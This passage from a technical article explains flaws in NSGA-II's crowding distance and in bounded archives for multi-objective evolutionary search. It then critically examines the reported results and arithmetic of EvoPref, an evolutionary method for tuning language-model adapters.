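| Isolated solution | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The isolated solution differs from each of the others by 100 points on two objectives. A sensible spacing rule would keep it and delete one of two nearly identical solutions.

Crowding distance instead removes the most isolated solution first. On the first objective, the sorted scores are 101, 100, 99, 0 and 0, and the isolated solution scores 100, so its neighbours are 101 and 99. The gap of 2 between them, divided by the range of 101, contributes 2/101 to its crowding distance. The same happens on the other three objectives, for a total of 8/101, or about 0.08. This is by far the smallest distance, since every other solution gets at least 99/101 from each objective.

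Zheng and Doerr then proved that the flaw can, in practice, stop NSGA-II from ever finishing a very easy task. In their three-objective problem, a string of n bits gets one score for its zeros, another for the ones in its first half, and a third for the ones in its second half. The three scores always add up to n, so no string dominates another and every string is optimal. The algorithm only has to keep one string for each possible combination of scores, and with 40 bits there are 441 combinations.

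The proof uses the fact that strings with the same score on an objective sit next to one another in the sorted list. Only the first and last strings in such a run have a neighbour with a different score, so the rest get zero from that objective. This means that at most two strings per distinct score can get more than zero. With 40 bits, the three objectives have 41, 21 and 21 possible scores, 83 in total, so at most 166 strings can have a crowding distance above zero.

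If the population has 441 members, just enough to cover the front, the pool has 882, and at least 716 of them have a distance of zero. NSGA-II deletes 441 members chosen at random from those with zero distance. Some combinations of scores lose all their strings, and mutation does not restore those combinations fast enough. Zheng and Doerr proved that a population up to any fixed multiple of the front's size will, with overwhelming probability, miss a constant fraction of the front for a number of generations that grows exponentially with n². Deleting solutions one at a time does not help, because removing a string with zero distance leaves the other distances unchanged.

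The experiments agree with the theorem. NSGA-II was given a population 16 times the size of the 441-point front. After 1,000 generations, parents and offspring together covered an average of 291 points over ten runs. GSEMO failed badly on the two-objective trap, but it covered all of a four-objective version that also has 441 points, after about 88,000 evaluations on average. It keeps one solution for every undominated combination of scores, however many there are, so it needs no spacing rule.

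Real problems have solutions that are not optimal. In *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*, Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca (2024) proved a similar exponential result for four or more objectives on a problem in which most solutions are dominated. The first layer still exceeds the population size before the search has found the whole front, and from then on NSGA-II uses crowding distance to decide which solutions to keep.

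Extra objectives also make survival depend more on the spacing rule. If the objectives are unrelated, one of two random solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2 for two objectives, 1/4 for three and 1/8 for four. In a random pool of 64, the first layer has about 5 members on average with two objectives and about 12 with three. Selection then raises the first layer's share of the population further. Zheng and Doerr cite experiments by Purshouse and Fleming in which that share quickly approached 100%. Sorting into layers then decides very little, so survival depends mostly on the spacing rule, which has become unreliable.

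### Other ways to space a population

Several algorithms keep the sorting into layers but replace crowding distance. NSGA-III keeps solutions close to reference points, which are target trade-offs that the user spreads out in advance. SMS-EMOA deletes the solution whose loss would least reduce the hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of all score combinations that the set dominates. In the six-adapter example, removing B would shrink this area by 0.0030 and removing C would shrink it by 0.0036, so SMS-EMOA would also delete B. Both algorithms provably cover the simple fronts that NSGA-II fails to cover, although NSGA-III needs enough reference points to do so. Hypervolume also becomes slow to calculate with many objectives.

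MOEA/D splits the task into many single-objective problems, such as weighted averages of the objectives with different weights, and solves them at the same time instead of ranking solutions by layers as NSGA-II does. The choice of problems determines how the solutions spread.

Zheng, Gao and Doerr repaired crowding distance with a version they call truthful crowding distance. It still sorts the solutions on each objective, from best to worst, but it measures the distance from each solution to the closest one above it in the list, counting the differences on all objectives. Two solutions with similar helpfulness but very different harmlessness therefore no longer count as close. The top solution in each list gets an infinite distance, and every other solution's crowding distance is the sum of its distances from all the lists. With this change alone, NSGA-II covers the many-objective test fronts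 in polynomial time, about as fast as NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA. For the two-objective adapters B and C, truthful crowding distance gives the same values as before, 0.97 and 1.17.

The difference appears with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the three objectives on which Guo and colleagues score their adapters. In an invented example, six of seven adapters form three near-identical pairs.

| Adapters | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
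|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.11 |
| Second pair | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Third pair | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| Balanced adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No adapter dominates another, and every one except the balanced adapter does very poorly on at least one objective. If only six can survive, selection by the original crowding distance deletes the balanced adapter, because its distance is 0.08 and all the others have at least 1.46. Truthful crowding distance gives the balanced adapter 3.0. In each pair of near-copies, it gives one adapter an infinite distance and the other at most 2.04, so a near-copy is deleted instead.

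Reference points, hypervolume and truthful crowding distance still work from scores alone, so none of them would save an adapter for its unusual answers.

### What the theorems imply for adapters

The exponential results are less worrying for a search over language-model adapters because the proofs concern exact coverage, in which the population must contain every point of a finite front. Nobody expects that of 32 adapters, the population size Guo and colleagues used. A developer who wants several useful trade-offs doesn't need most of the front, and in experiments by Doerr and colleagues, NSGA-II quickly found a constant fraction of the front before progress stalled.

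The ties that the proof relies on should also be rare. Suppose each of three scores is the share of 50 prompts that an adapter handles well. Each score then has 51 possible values, so up to 306 adapters could have a crowding distance above zero. NSGA-II would pool only 64 adapters, so that limit has no effect. Scores that average finer grades would produce even fewer ties.

The misplaced neighbours are a more serious concern because they do not depend on ties or population size. Zheng and Doerr point out that their five-solution example also applies to problems with continuous scores. In a small population of adapters, misplaced neighbours will probably cause uneven spacing and occasionally the loss of a balanced adapter, as in the table above, though real scores will seldom line up so badly. In *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms*,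 Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues tested NSGA-II on 18 types of artificial problem to see how general its reported decline was, and found that problems with many objectives are not always difficult for it.

Theory about approximation is closer to the adapter case, because it concerns how well a population can represent a front too large to cover. *Proven Approximation Guarantees in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Alghouass, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) proves better guarantees for SPEA2 than for NSGA-II, which uses crowding distance. When SPEA2 has too many undominated solutions, it deletes the one closest to its nearest neighbour and breaks ties by the next nearest, so a solution far from all the others is safe. It uses a cruder measure of distance for dominated solutions, which is where it lost whole clusters of strings.

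Replacing crowding distance in an adapter search would add almost no computing time. A pool of 64 adapters has 2,016 pairs, and a computer can calculate all their distances in a fraction of a second, whereas scoring even one adapter requires generating and grading a batch of answers.

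## What an archive keeps and what it loses

NSGA-II's population supplies the parents of each new generation, and at the end of the run it is the set of solutions the user receives. When NSGA-II deletes good solutions for lack of room, it keeps no record of them. A later solution only has to compete with the current members, even if a deleted solution was better.

A separate archive stores the best solutions found so far, which leaves the population free to explore. Some algorithms use the archive only for storage, while others also select parents from it. Either way, the archive needs a rule for adding and removing solutions, and when its size is limited, many popular rules have the same flaw as NSGA-II's population.

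### How an archive can get worse

*Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023) illustrates the flaw with a three-place archive. When the archive is full and no solution dominates another, it deletes the one with the smallest crowding distance, as NSGA-II does. The following scores are invented to fit the paper's example.

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.50 |
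| b | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| e | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The archive holds a, b and c when d arrives. None of the four dominates another, and the rule keeps a and c because they have the extreme scores. The crowding distance is 1.20 for b and 1.25 for d, so the rule deletes b.

Adapter e arrives next. It is worse than b on both scores, but b is no longer in the archive, and none of the remaining three adapters dominates e. The rule deletes d because its crowding distance is 1.00, compared with 1.20 for e. The archive now holds a, c and e, which is a worse set for every user than the a, b and c it held two steps earlier.

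An archiving rule can leave a worse archive after seeing more solutions, which researchers call deterioration. In *On Sequential Online Archiving of Objective Vectors*, López-Ibáñez, Knowles and Laumanns (2011) constructed a sequence of solutions for which NSGA-II's rule, with an archive limited to 20 solutions, left a worse archive after the 58th solution than after the 56th. They report similar sequences for SPEA2. According to Li and colleagues, the rules of NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA can also make an archive worse.

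An archive's losses can accumulate. In *Is Our Archiving Reliable?*, Li (2021) fed 47 solutions, 11 of them optimal, to archives with ten places. The archive using NSGA-II's rule ended with two optimal solutions and 35.7% of the full front's hypervolume. Those using the rules of SMS-EMOA and NSGA-III each kept ten optimal solutions and 98.5% of the hypervolume. Li designed the sequence to exploit the flaw. He also presented the solutions one at a time, whereas NSGA-II normally compares a generation of offspring with their parents at once.

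Deterioration also occurs on standard test problems. *An Empirical Investigation* (Li and Yao, 2019) tested eight archiving rules on 37 problems with two to five objectives and found deterioration with all eight, though its extent varied greatly. On one of these problems, according to Li's web page *multi objective archiving*, only 34% of NSGA-II's final population was optimal. Each of the other solutions was worse than one the run had already found and discarded.

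### Why no bounded archive is always right

Knowles and Corne proved that an archive with a fixed capacity cannot be guaranteed to hold as many undominated solutions as it has room for. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that such an archive therefore cannot always hold the best possible selection of the solutions presented to it.

An archive with three places shows why. Suppose four adapters arrive with scores of (0.9, 0.6), (0.8, 0.7), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.9). None dominates another, so the rule has to delete one before anyone knows what the search will find. If it deletes (0.8, 0.7), the next arrival might be (0.75, 0.95), which dominates (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.9) and removes both. The archive then has two solutions and an empty place that the deleted adapter, which neither solution dominates, could have filled. Deleting (0.7, 0.8) causes the same loss if (0.95, 0.75) comes next.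 Deleting (0.9, 0.6) goes wrong if (0.85, 0.95) comes next, and deleting (0.6, 0.9) goes wrong if (0.95, 0.85) does.

### Grids, boxes and neighbours

Knowles and Corne (1999), in *The Pareto Archived Evolution Strategy*, built an algorithm, PAES, around an archive. PAES has no population in the usual sense. It keeps one current solution, mutates a copy of it and discards the copy if the current solution dominates it. Otherwise it compares the copy with the archive:

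1. If any member of the archive dominates the copy, PAES rejects it.
2. If the copy dominates any members, it enters and they leave.
3. If neither is true and there is a free place, the copy enters.
4. If the archive is full, PAES counts the members in each box of a grid laid over the scores. The copy replaces a member from the most crowded box, provided that its own box is less crowded.

In cases 3 and 4, the copy becomes the new current solution only if it lies in a less crowded box than the old one. In a test on routing calls through a telephone network, Knowles and Corne halved the range of each of three objectives five times, which gave 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 boxes for an archive of 100 solutions. They also tested two versions without the archive. One accepted every copy that the current solution did not dominate, and the other accepted only copies that dominated it. Both gave very poor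 results. The archive in PAES therefore guides the search as well as storing its results. But case 4 can delete a good solution and later admit a worse one, so the archive can deteriorate.

Laumanns, Thiele and colleagues (2002), in *Combining convergence and diversity in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, prevented this by giving up some precision. One of their rules divides the space of scores into boxes whose upper edge on each objective is 1 + ε times the lower edge. With ε = 0.05, one box covers scores from about 0.78 to 0.82. Each box can hold one solution, and a new solution that falls in an occupied box replaces the existing one only if it dominates it. The archive accepts a new solution in an empty box only if no occupied box is at least as good on every objective, and it then removes the solutions in any boxes that the new solution's box dominates.

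Nothing the search has found ever dominates a member of the archive. Suppose solution e occupies a box and the archive rejects solution f from the same box, where neither dominates the other. Any solution that later replaces e must dominate e. If f dominated that replacement, f would also dominate e, which it does not. A similar argument covers solutions in different boxes. For every solution found, the archive also holds one within a factor of 1.05 of it on every objective.

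The drawback is that ε determines the archive's size. If all scores lie between 0.5 and 1, an archive with two objectives and ε = 0.05 can hold at most 16 solutions, even if the user wants more. Laumanns and colleagues also described a version that enlarges ε whenever the archive exceeds a chosen size, but it cannot reduce ε again. López-Ibáñez and colleagues tested this version with a limit of ten solutions, using sequences whose early scores varied far more than those on the final front. After 4,000 of the 10,000 solutions, the archive held only one. A later rule with boxes of several sizes kept all ten places filled, but it no longer guaranteed that no solution found earlier dominated any member of the archive.

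SPEA2 uses distances between solutions instead of a grid. Zitzler, Laumanns and Thiele (2001), in *SPEA2*, gave it a population and an archive of fixed size, and only members of the archive become parents. In each generation, SPEA2 copies every undominated solution from both groups into the new archive. If places remain, it fills them with the dominated solutions that have the lowest values of

F = R + 1/(σ + 2)

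R is zero for an undominated solution. For a dominated solution, R is the sum of the numbers of solutions that each of its dominators dominates. σ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the space of scores, where k is the square root of the combined size of the two groups. With 32 solutions in each, k is 8. The second term is never more than one half and R is a whole number, so crowding affects the ranking only among solutions with equal R. If there are too many undominated solutions, SPEA2 deletes some by its nearest-neighbour rule.

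Alghouass and colleagues proved that a simplified SPEA2 reaches an evenly spaced population on an easy two-objective problem. Yet SPEA2's archive failed badly when López-Ibáñez and colleagues gave it 2,000 undominated solutions in order along a straight line. The archive had room for 20 solutions, and it kept the first 19 and the most recent one, with a widening gap between them. The results are compatible because mutation can produce a lost solution again in the easy problem, whereas each of the 2,000 solutions appeared only once.

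### The order of arrival

Li tested the effect of order more widely, on fronts shaped like a straight line or a flat triangle, which researchers had considered easy. For each front, Li presented the same solutions in several orders. The line had 201 solutions and an archive of ten, and the triangle had 5,151 solutions and an archive of 105. The table gives the percentage of the full front's hypervolume that each final archive retained.

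| Order of arrival | NSGA-II | SMS-EMOA | MOEA/D | NSGA-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, from one end to the other | 92.2 | 89.5 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Triangle, from the edges inwards | 92.3 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Triangle, from the centre outwards | 95.1 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Hypervolume makes the differences on the triangle look smaller than they are. As in Li's other tests, solutions arrived one at a time. When they arrived from the centre outwards, MOEA/D and NSGA-III finished with most of their archive along the edges and only a few solutions inside. Both measure solutions against the best scores found so far, and those scores kept changing when solutions arrived in that order. NSGA-II did best on the line because crowding distance doesn't need such a reference.

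An adapter search that starts from one fine-tuned model and spreads by small mutations might well move outwards from the centre. If so, some of these rules would tend to lose the balanced adapters it found early.

### Keeping every undominated solution

An unbounded archive avoids all these problems. It rejects a new solution if an existing member dominates it, and it removes only members that the new solution dominates. It therefore always holds exactly the Pareto front of everything the search has found, whatever the order of arrival. When the search ends, someone can pick a small, well-spaced subset from the whole front.

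An unbounded archive requires storage and comparisons, which become a burden when a search produces millions of undominated solutions. Li and colleagues recommend unbounded archives for problems where evaluation is resource-intensive and the search can test relatively few solutions. Searches over language-model adapters fit that description. An adapter with r = 16 on 64 square matrices of 4,096 rows takes up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. A search with 32 new adapters in each of 100 generations would produce 3,200 of them, or about 54 gigabytes if it kept every one, which fits on an ordinary disk. The archive is only as reliable as its scores, though, because an adapter that scored well by luck could stay in it indefinitely.

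An unbounded archive is less suitable as a source of parents, because regions where the search has found many solutions would supply most of the offspring. Li and colleagues suggest using a small population to explore and a large archive to store solutions, so that it matters less if the population deteriorates.

### Cells defined by behaviour

Every rule described so far uses only scores to determine what the archive keeps. Li and colleagues use "solution" to mean a point in the space of scores, and they do not cover archives that maintain other kinds of variety.

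Quality-diversity algorithms sort solutions by what they do. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses a behaviour descriptor, a measurement of what a solution does apart from how well it scores, and divides its possible values into cells. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of generating pictures of a celebrity from a written prompt. The score is how well the picture matches the prompt, and the descriptor could be the person's age or hair length.

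MAP-Elites repeatedly copies stored solutions, mutates the copies and measures each one's score and behaviour. A copy fills the cell for its behaviour if that cell is empty, and otherwise replaces the occupant only if it scores higher. A cell's score can therefore never fall, because a single score shows which of two solutions is better unless they tie. Pareto archives can deteriorate because often neither of two solutions dominates the other.

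Suppose MAP-Elites uses the average length of an adapter's answers as its descriptor. One adapter scores (0.80, 0.80) and writes about 60 words, and another scores (0.78, 0.79) and writes about 300. A Pareto archive rejects the second because the first dominates it, while MAP-Elites keeps both because their lengths put them in different cells. If two other adapters write equally long answers and score (0.86, 0.76) and (0.72, 0.96), a Pareto archive keeps both. MAP-Elites needs a single score to compare them, and if that score is the plain average, it keeps only the second.

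Multi-objective quality-diversity combines the two by keeping a small Pareto front in each cell. In the original algorithm, MOME, the search picks a cell at random, then a solution from that cell's front, and mutates it. The offspring joins the cell for its own behaviour if nothing there dominates it. Janmohamed and colleagues describe its use in designing building sites, where each cell corresponded to a number of buildings and held designs with different trade-offs between ventilation and noise. All four adapters in the example above could survive in such an archive if their lengths placed them in suitable cells. If each front has limited space, however, the algorithm must still choose which solutions to delete within each cell.

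MOME also relies on random mutation, which is slow for neural networks with many weights. Janmohamed and colleagues therefore added mutations that use gradients to move towards chosen trade-offs between objectives. Their version matched or beat earlier methods on six simulated robot-walking tasks.

Both kinds of archive can be called grids, but PAES divides up the scores and MAP-Elites divides up behaviour. A grid like the 1,000-cell one that Guo and colleagues use for adapters protects variety in behaviour only if its axes measure behaviour, and then only the variety that the descriptor captures. If the descriptor is answer length, two adapters that write equally long answers compete for the same cell, even if one tells puns and the other stories. If the descriptor were the number of different jokes in ten samples, the grid would keep adapters that tell varied jokes, but it would also reserve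 cells for repetitive ones.

An archive can only store what the search has found. An unbounded Pareto archive is guaranteed to keep a complete record of the best trade-offs so far, the ε rule an approximate one, and MAP-Elites the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. An archive that also supplies parents influences where the search goes next, but a cell stays empty until mutation or crossover produces a solution that belongs there. Storage doesn't change the solutions either, so an adapter that produces repetitive outputs will still produce them after retrieval.

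## EvoPref: NSGA-II and an archive applied to language-model adapters

EvoPref maintains a population of 32 adapters that NSGA-II breeds from and an archive of adapters the search has found. Guo and colleagues present it as a remedy for preference collapse and report that it covers many more kinds of preference than DPO and similar methods, with no loss of quality. But they do not explain how they compared an archive of nearly 200 adapters with a single model, and several of their figures are inconsistent with each other. Guo's doctoral thesis describes a second version and adds a comparison with a set of 28 DPO-trained models, which the paper lacks.

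### One generation of EvoPref

The base model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an openly released model that could already follow instructions. Each adapter has rank 16 and changes two matrices in every layer, for a total of about 6.8 million numbers. The search starts with 32 adapters made of small random numbers and runs for 50 generations. In each one, the program does the following:

1. It draws 256 prompts from HH-RLHF, and all 32 adapters answer them.
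2. It gives each adapter three scores between 0 and 1. A reward model rates helpfulness, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 labels each answer safe or unsafe, and honesty is the adapter's accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA.
3. It offers each adapter to the archive.
4. It ranks the population by non-dominated sorting and crowding distance, and picks parents by binary tournament.
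5. It makes 32 offspring by adding random noise to the parents' numbers. With a probability of 0.3, it also mixes an offspring with an adapter from the archive.

The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.01. Every ten generations, the program multiplies it by 1.2 if more than a fifth of offspring improved on their parents, and otherwise by about 0.95. A run allows only five such changes, so the standard deviation stays between about 0.008 and 0.025. A full run tests 1,600 adapters on about 410,000 answers and uses 48 GPU-hours, the same budget that Guo and colleagues gave every rival method.

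The published pseudocode evaluates only 32 adapters per generation and does not show NSGA-II's usual pooling of parents and offspring, so good parents may survive only in the archive.

The archive divides each of the three scores into ten equal intervals, which makes 1,000 cells. An adapter that scores 0.86 for helpfulness, 0.76 for harmlessness and 0.53 for honesty belongs in the cell for 0.8–0.9, 0.7–0.8 and 0.5–0.6. The adapter enters the archive if that cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there.

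Under this rule, an adapter leaves the archive only when a better one replaces it, so the archive avoids the deterioration that affects NSGA-II's population. It is not strictly a Pareto archive, though, because the pseudocode never compares adapters in different cells. A poor adapter from the first generation can therefore stay in the archive even after a later one in another cell does better on all three scores. The prompts also change every generation, so a new adapter and the one it might replace have usually been scored on different prompts.

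All three axes of the grid are scores, and NSGA-II selects on the same scores, so any gain in the variety of answers would have to be a side effect of the spread in scores.

### The reported results

Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times and report medians. ORPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that optimises a single objective, here a weighted average of the three scores. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are the multi-objective algorithms described earlier, applied to the same three scores as EvoPref. Lower values are better for Self-BLEU and the collapse rate.

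| Method | Coverage (%) | Self-BLEU | Collapse rate (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1 | 0.414 | 23.3 | 74.9 |
| ORPO | 70.0 | 0.389 | 20.6 | 75.0 |
| CMA-ES | 72.5 | 0.361 | 18.1 | 74.0 |
| MOEA/D | 76.9 | 0.342 | 15.5 | 74.5 |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2 | 0.327 | 14.1 | 74.8 |
| EvoPref | 82.5 | 0.297 | 11.0 | 75.5 |

Variation between random seeds cannot explain the difference in coverage, because the middle half of EvoPref's runs lies between 80.8% and 84.1%, and the middle half of ORPO's between 68.4% and 72.1%. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can tell which of two answers is better, EvoPref leads by only half a point, and the middle halves of the two methods' runs overlap almost completely.

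EvoPref also did slightly better than ORPO on safety, with 91.2% safe answers to adversarial prompts against 89.7%, and on TruthfulQA, with 53.3% against 51.5%. Both tests give EvoPref an advantage. Llama Guard, which judged the safety test, also supplied the harmlessness score during EvoPref's search, and the 817 TruthfulQA questions include the 100 that the search used. EvoPref's 1.8-point lead on TruthfulQA is about 15 questions, all of which could be among those 100.

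The archive does give users a choice of trade-offs. When Guo and colleagues picked the adapter with the best harmlessness score, 93.8% of its answers were safe, and it still scored 74.8% on RewardBench. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that the search had not used, 91.2% of its answers were safe, compared with 86.4% for ORPO.

### What coverage measures

Guo and colleagues sort prompts into 50 clusters and define coverage as the percentage of clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. They chose 60% because it is significantly better than chance. This suggests that chance is 50%, and that accuracy means how often a model favours whichever of two answers people preferred.

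If so, high coverage means that a model, or a set of models, agrees with raters on many kinds of prompt, but coverage doesn't measure variety. A model that always sides with the majority of raters could reach 100% and still tell everyone the same joke about coffee. It would also ignore every minority preference, which is complete preference collapse.

Guo and colleagues don't explain how they scored a whole archive. They might have averaged over its adapters, picked one of them, or counted a cluster as covered if any adapter passed. The last rule would favour large archives. For example, if two adapters each pass 35 of the 50 clusters and fail on different ones, the pair covers all 50, but a person who uses either adapter gets only 35.

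Counting the best adapter for each cluster would also let EvoPref pass some clusters by luck. A cluster needs roughly 70 comparisons for 60% accuracy to be significantly above chance. With 70, a model whose true accuracy is 55% would score at least 60% by luck about one time in six. If ten such models made independent errors, at least one would do so 84% of the time. Adapters on the same base model share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still favour EvoPref over a single model.

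The published figures also cannot be medians of coverage as defined. With 50 clusters, each run's coverage is a multiple of 2%. The median of 30 runs is the midpoint of the two middle values, so it must be a whole number, but only one of the six medians in the table is (ORPO's 70.0). Guo and colleagues may have averaged over repeated evaluations without mentioning it. Averaging over the adapters in an archive would not explain DPO's 67.1, because DPO produces one model per run.

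The other two measures capture variety more directly, but they have a similar limitation. Self-BLEU depends on which answers go into the set. If EvoPref's answers came from many adapters and ORPO's from one model, the comparison is between diversity across models and diversity within one model. Guo and colleagues' reading of 100 sampled answers suggests this, since they attribute EvoPref's variety to different archive members, some concise and others cautious. The collapse rate is the percentage of prompts with more than 90% "template similarity", but they do not define the templates or state which answers they compared. They do not say that any of these figures measures the variety of one adapter sampled repeatedly.

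### Where the gain comes from

EvoPref differs from DPO and ORPO in both its training signal and its search method, so either or both could explain any difference in coverage. DPO and ORPO learn from the human choices in HH-RLHF, whereas EvoPref uses only the prompts from that dataset and learns from three automatic scores.

Comparing EvoPref with CMA-ES helps show how much of its gain depends on Pareto mechanisms. CMA-ES uses the same three scores, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but it has no dominance ranking, crowding distance or archive, and it returns one adapter. Its coverage is still 72.5%. EvoPref leads DPO by 15.4 points, and CMA-ES leads DPO by 5.4, about a third as much. Over ORPO, EvoPref leads by 12.5 points and CMA-ES by 2.5, a fifth as much. The CMA-ES result is uncertain because Guo and colleagues do not describe which version they used. It must have been a reduced one,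 since standard CMA-ES stores a number for every pair of parameters, about 46 trillion for an adapter of this size.

They also tested EvoPref with parts removed or changed.

| Variant | Coverage (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoPref with 64 adapters | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| EvoPref (32 adapters) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Without its crossover method | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| With 8 adapters | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Without the archive | 71.2 | 73.1 |
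| Without crowding distance | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Random | 68.8 | 71.3 |

The last row appears to be random search, which samples adapters and keeps the one with the best weighted average. Its coverage is higher than DPO's 67.1%, although it doesn't use earlier samples to choose later ones and scores much worse on RewardBench. The higher coverage is odd if accuracy means agreement with the choices in HH-RLHF, since DPO trains on those choices.

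One plausible explanation is that the base model already covered close to 70% of the clusters and the random adapters barely changed it. DPO would then have improved quality without widening coverage. Guo and colleagues report no results for the base model without an adapter, so readers cannot check this explanation. The missing results also matter for their main claim. If the base model covered 85% of the clusters, DPO caused a collapse that EvoPref mostly avoided. If it covered 69%, DPO hardly reduced coverage, and EvoPref added coverage that the base model never had.

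The ablations also show a strange dependence between the archive and crowding distance. Coverage is 2.4 points above random search with crowding distance but no archive, 1.2 points above with the archive but no crowding distance, and 13.7 points above with both. Some of this dependence could arise because the archive supplies partners for crossover in EvoPref. But removing the crossover method lowers coverage by only 3.5 points, so that link does not explain much of the effect.

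The two mechanisms are not necessary for high coverage either. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA reach 76.9% and 78.2% without crowding distance or EvoPref's archive. SMS-EMOA, which spaces its population by hypervolume, scores 7 points higher than EvoPref with the archive removed. This is consistent with Zheng and Doerr's proof that crowding distance becomes unreliable with three objectives, though the two algorithms may differ in other ways.

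Without crowding distance, the set of language models handles fewer prompt clusters well. Guo and colleagues regard this drop as direct confirmation of the theorem by Dang, Opris and Sudholt on the limits of dominance. *Why Popular MOEAs Are Popular* points out that the few earlier proofs of an advantage for popular algorithms considered only the full Pareto front, on newly designed test problems. The drop in prompt clusters is a different kind of result and would need its own explanation.

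Quality may be part of that explanation. The ten evolutionary and random searches in the two tables rank in nearly the same order by coverage as by RewardBench score, with a rank correlation of 0.92. An adapter that is better at recognising preferred answers will pass more clusters, whether or not the set it belongs to is diverse. Quality cannot be the full explanation, though, because DPO and ORPO have high RewardBench scores and low coverage.

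The size of the set may also explain the differences in coverage. CMA-ES returns one adapter, MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA have populations of about 32, and EvoPref's archive holds 187 on average. Coverage rises in the same order, but EvoPref without its archive, which has a population of 32, covers slightly less than the single adapter from CMA-ES.

The paper does not compare EvoPref with a set of gradient-trained models, which would be a fair test of the set's contribution. The simplest such set would be several DPO models trained with different random seeds. Another option is rewarded soups, a method that fine-tunes one model for each reward and then averages their weights in different proportions. This method can produce many trade-offs from three training runs. Guo and colleagues argue that EvoPref can reach trade-offs that averaging misses, but they did not run rewarded soups.

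### A formula that fits one setting

Guo and colleagues support their results with a calculation. They suppose that there are about 50 "preference modes", regions in the space of possible models that each satisfy a different subset of preferences. A single gradient run ends in one of them. An archive, they argue, should find at least this share of them:

1 − exp(−μT / (g³ × c))

Here μ is the number of adapters, T the number of generations, g the number of intervals per score, and c the average number of archive cells per mode, which is about 4 according to the paper. The paper states that its settings give a share of about 0.80, close to the measured coverage.

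The stated values give a share of 0.33, not 0.80. With 32 adapters, 50 generations and 1,000 cells, the exponent is −1,600/4,000. The result is 0.80 only if c is left out.

The position of c also looks wrong. The argument comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. If each mode has four of the 1,000 cells and each new adapter lands in a random cell, an adapter has a 4/1,000 chance of finding a given mode. After 1,600 adapters, the expected share of modes found is 1 − exp(−1,600 × 4/1,000), or 99.8%. A mode with more cells should be easier to find, but the printed formula makes it harder.

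Guo and colleagues also measured coverage with other population sizes and grids. The table compares those measurements with values from the formula without c, the version that gives 0.80, assuming 50 generations in every case.

| Adapters | Intervals per score | Formula without c (%) | Measured coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 33 | 75.1 |
| 32 | 5 | 100 | 77.8 |
| 32 | 10 | 80 | 82.5 |
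| 32 | 15 | 38 | 82.1 |
| 32 | 20 | 18 | 81.4 |
| 64 | 10 | 96 | 84.2 |

The formula's value is close to the measured coverage only at the default setting. As the grid becomes finer, the formula's value falls from 100% to 18%, while measured coverage changes by no more than five points.

The analysis also makes assumptions that do not match the experiment. If 1,600 adapters landed at random in 1,000 cells, they would fill about 800, but the archives filled 187 on average. If a gradient run found one mode in 50, DPO's coverage would be 2%, but it was 67.1%. The modes in the formula are therefore not the clusters in the metric, so a match between the two percentages would have meant little even with correct arithmetic. Guo and colleagues do describe the analysis as motivation, not a guarantee.

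### What the archive contains

The final archives held 187 adapters on average, each in its own cell. Guo and colleagues divide them into three groups. The helpful group makes up 34%, with helpfulness above 0.82 and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85. The cautious group makes up 28%, with harmlessness above 0.90. The remaining 38% are balanced.

These numbers cannot all be right. The helpful group should contain about 64 adapters (34% of 187), but the grid has room for at most 40 of them. Each cell holds one adapter, and the group can cover two intervals for helpfulness (above 0.82), two for harmlessness (0.75–0.85) and at most ten for honesty, which gives 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 cells. The real limit is probably much lower, because adapters on one base model are very unlikely to have honesty scores ranging from 0 to 1. Either the archive was larger or finer than described, or the score ranges are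 only approximate.

Guo and colleagues also report that 23% of archive members lie in regions of the score space that no gradient run visited. They offer this as evidence that evolution finds what gradient training misses. But it also means that gradient runs visited the regions of the other 77%, or about 144 cells, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that gradient methods cluster in a narrow part of the space.

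The hypervolume figures have a similar problem. If hypervolume is calculated from raw scores and measured from zero, one adapter's hypervolume is the product of its three scores. Guo and colleagues report 0.71 for CMA-ES, which would require every score to be at least 0.71, but its accuracy on the full TruthfulQA is 51.1%. They probably rescaled the scores first. They do not explain how, so readers cannot tell how large a spread EvoPref's hypervolume of 0.84 represents.

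Still, the search probably did spread its adapters along a real trade-off. Helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.67 across the archive, as one would expect if more helpful adapters are also riskier. But the inconsistencies make it hard to know how many useful alternatives the search found.

### A second version, with distance between answers as an objective

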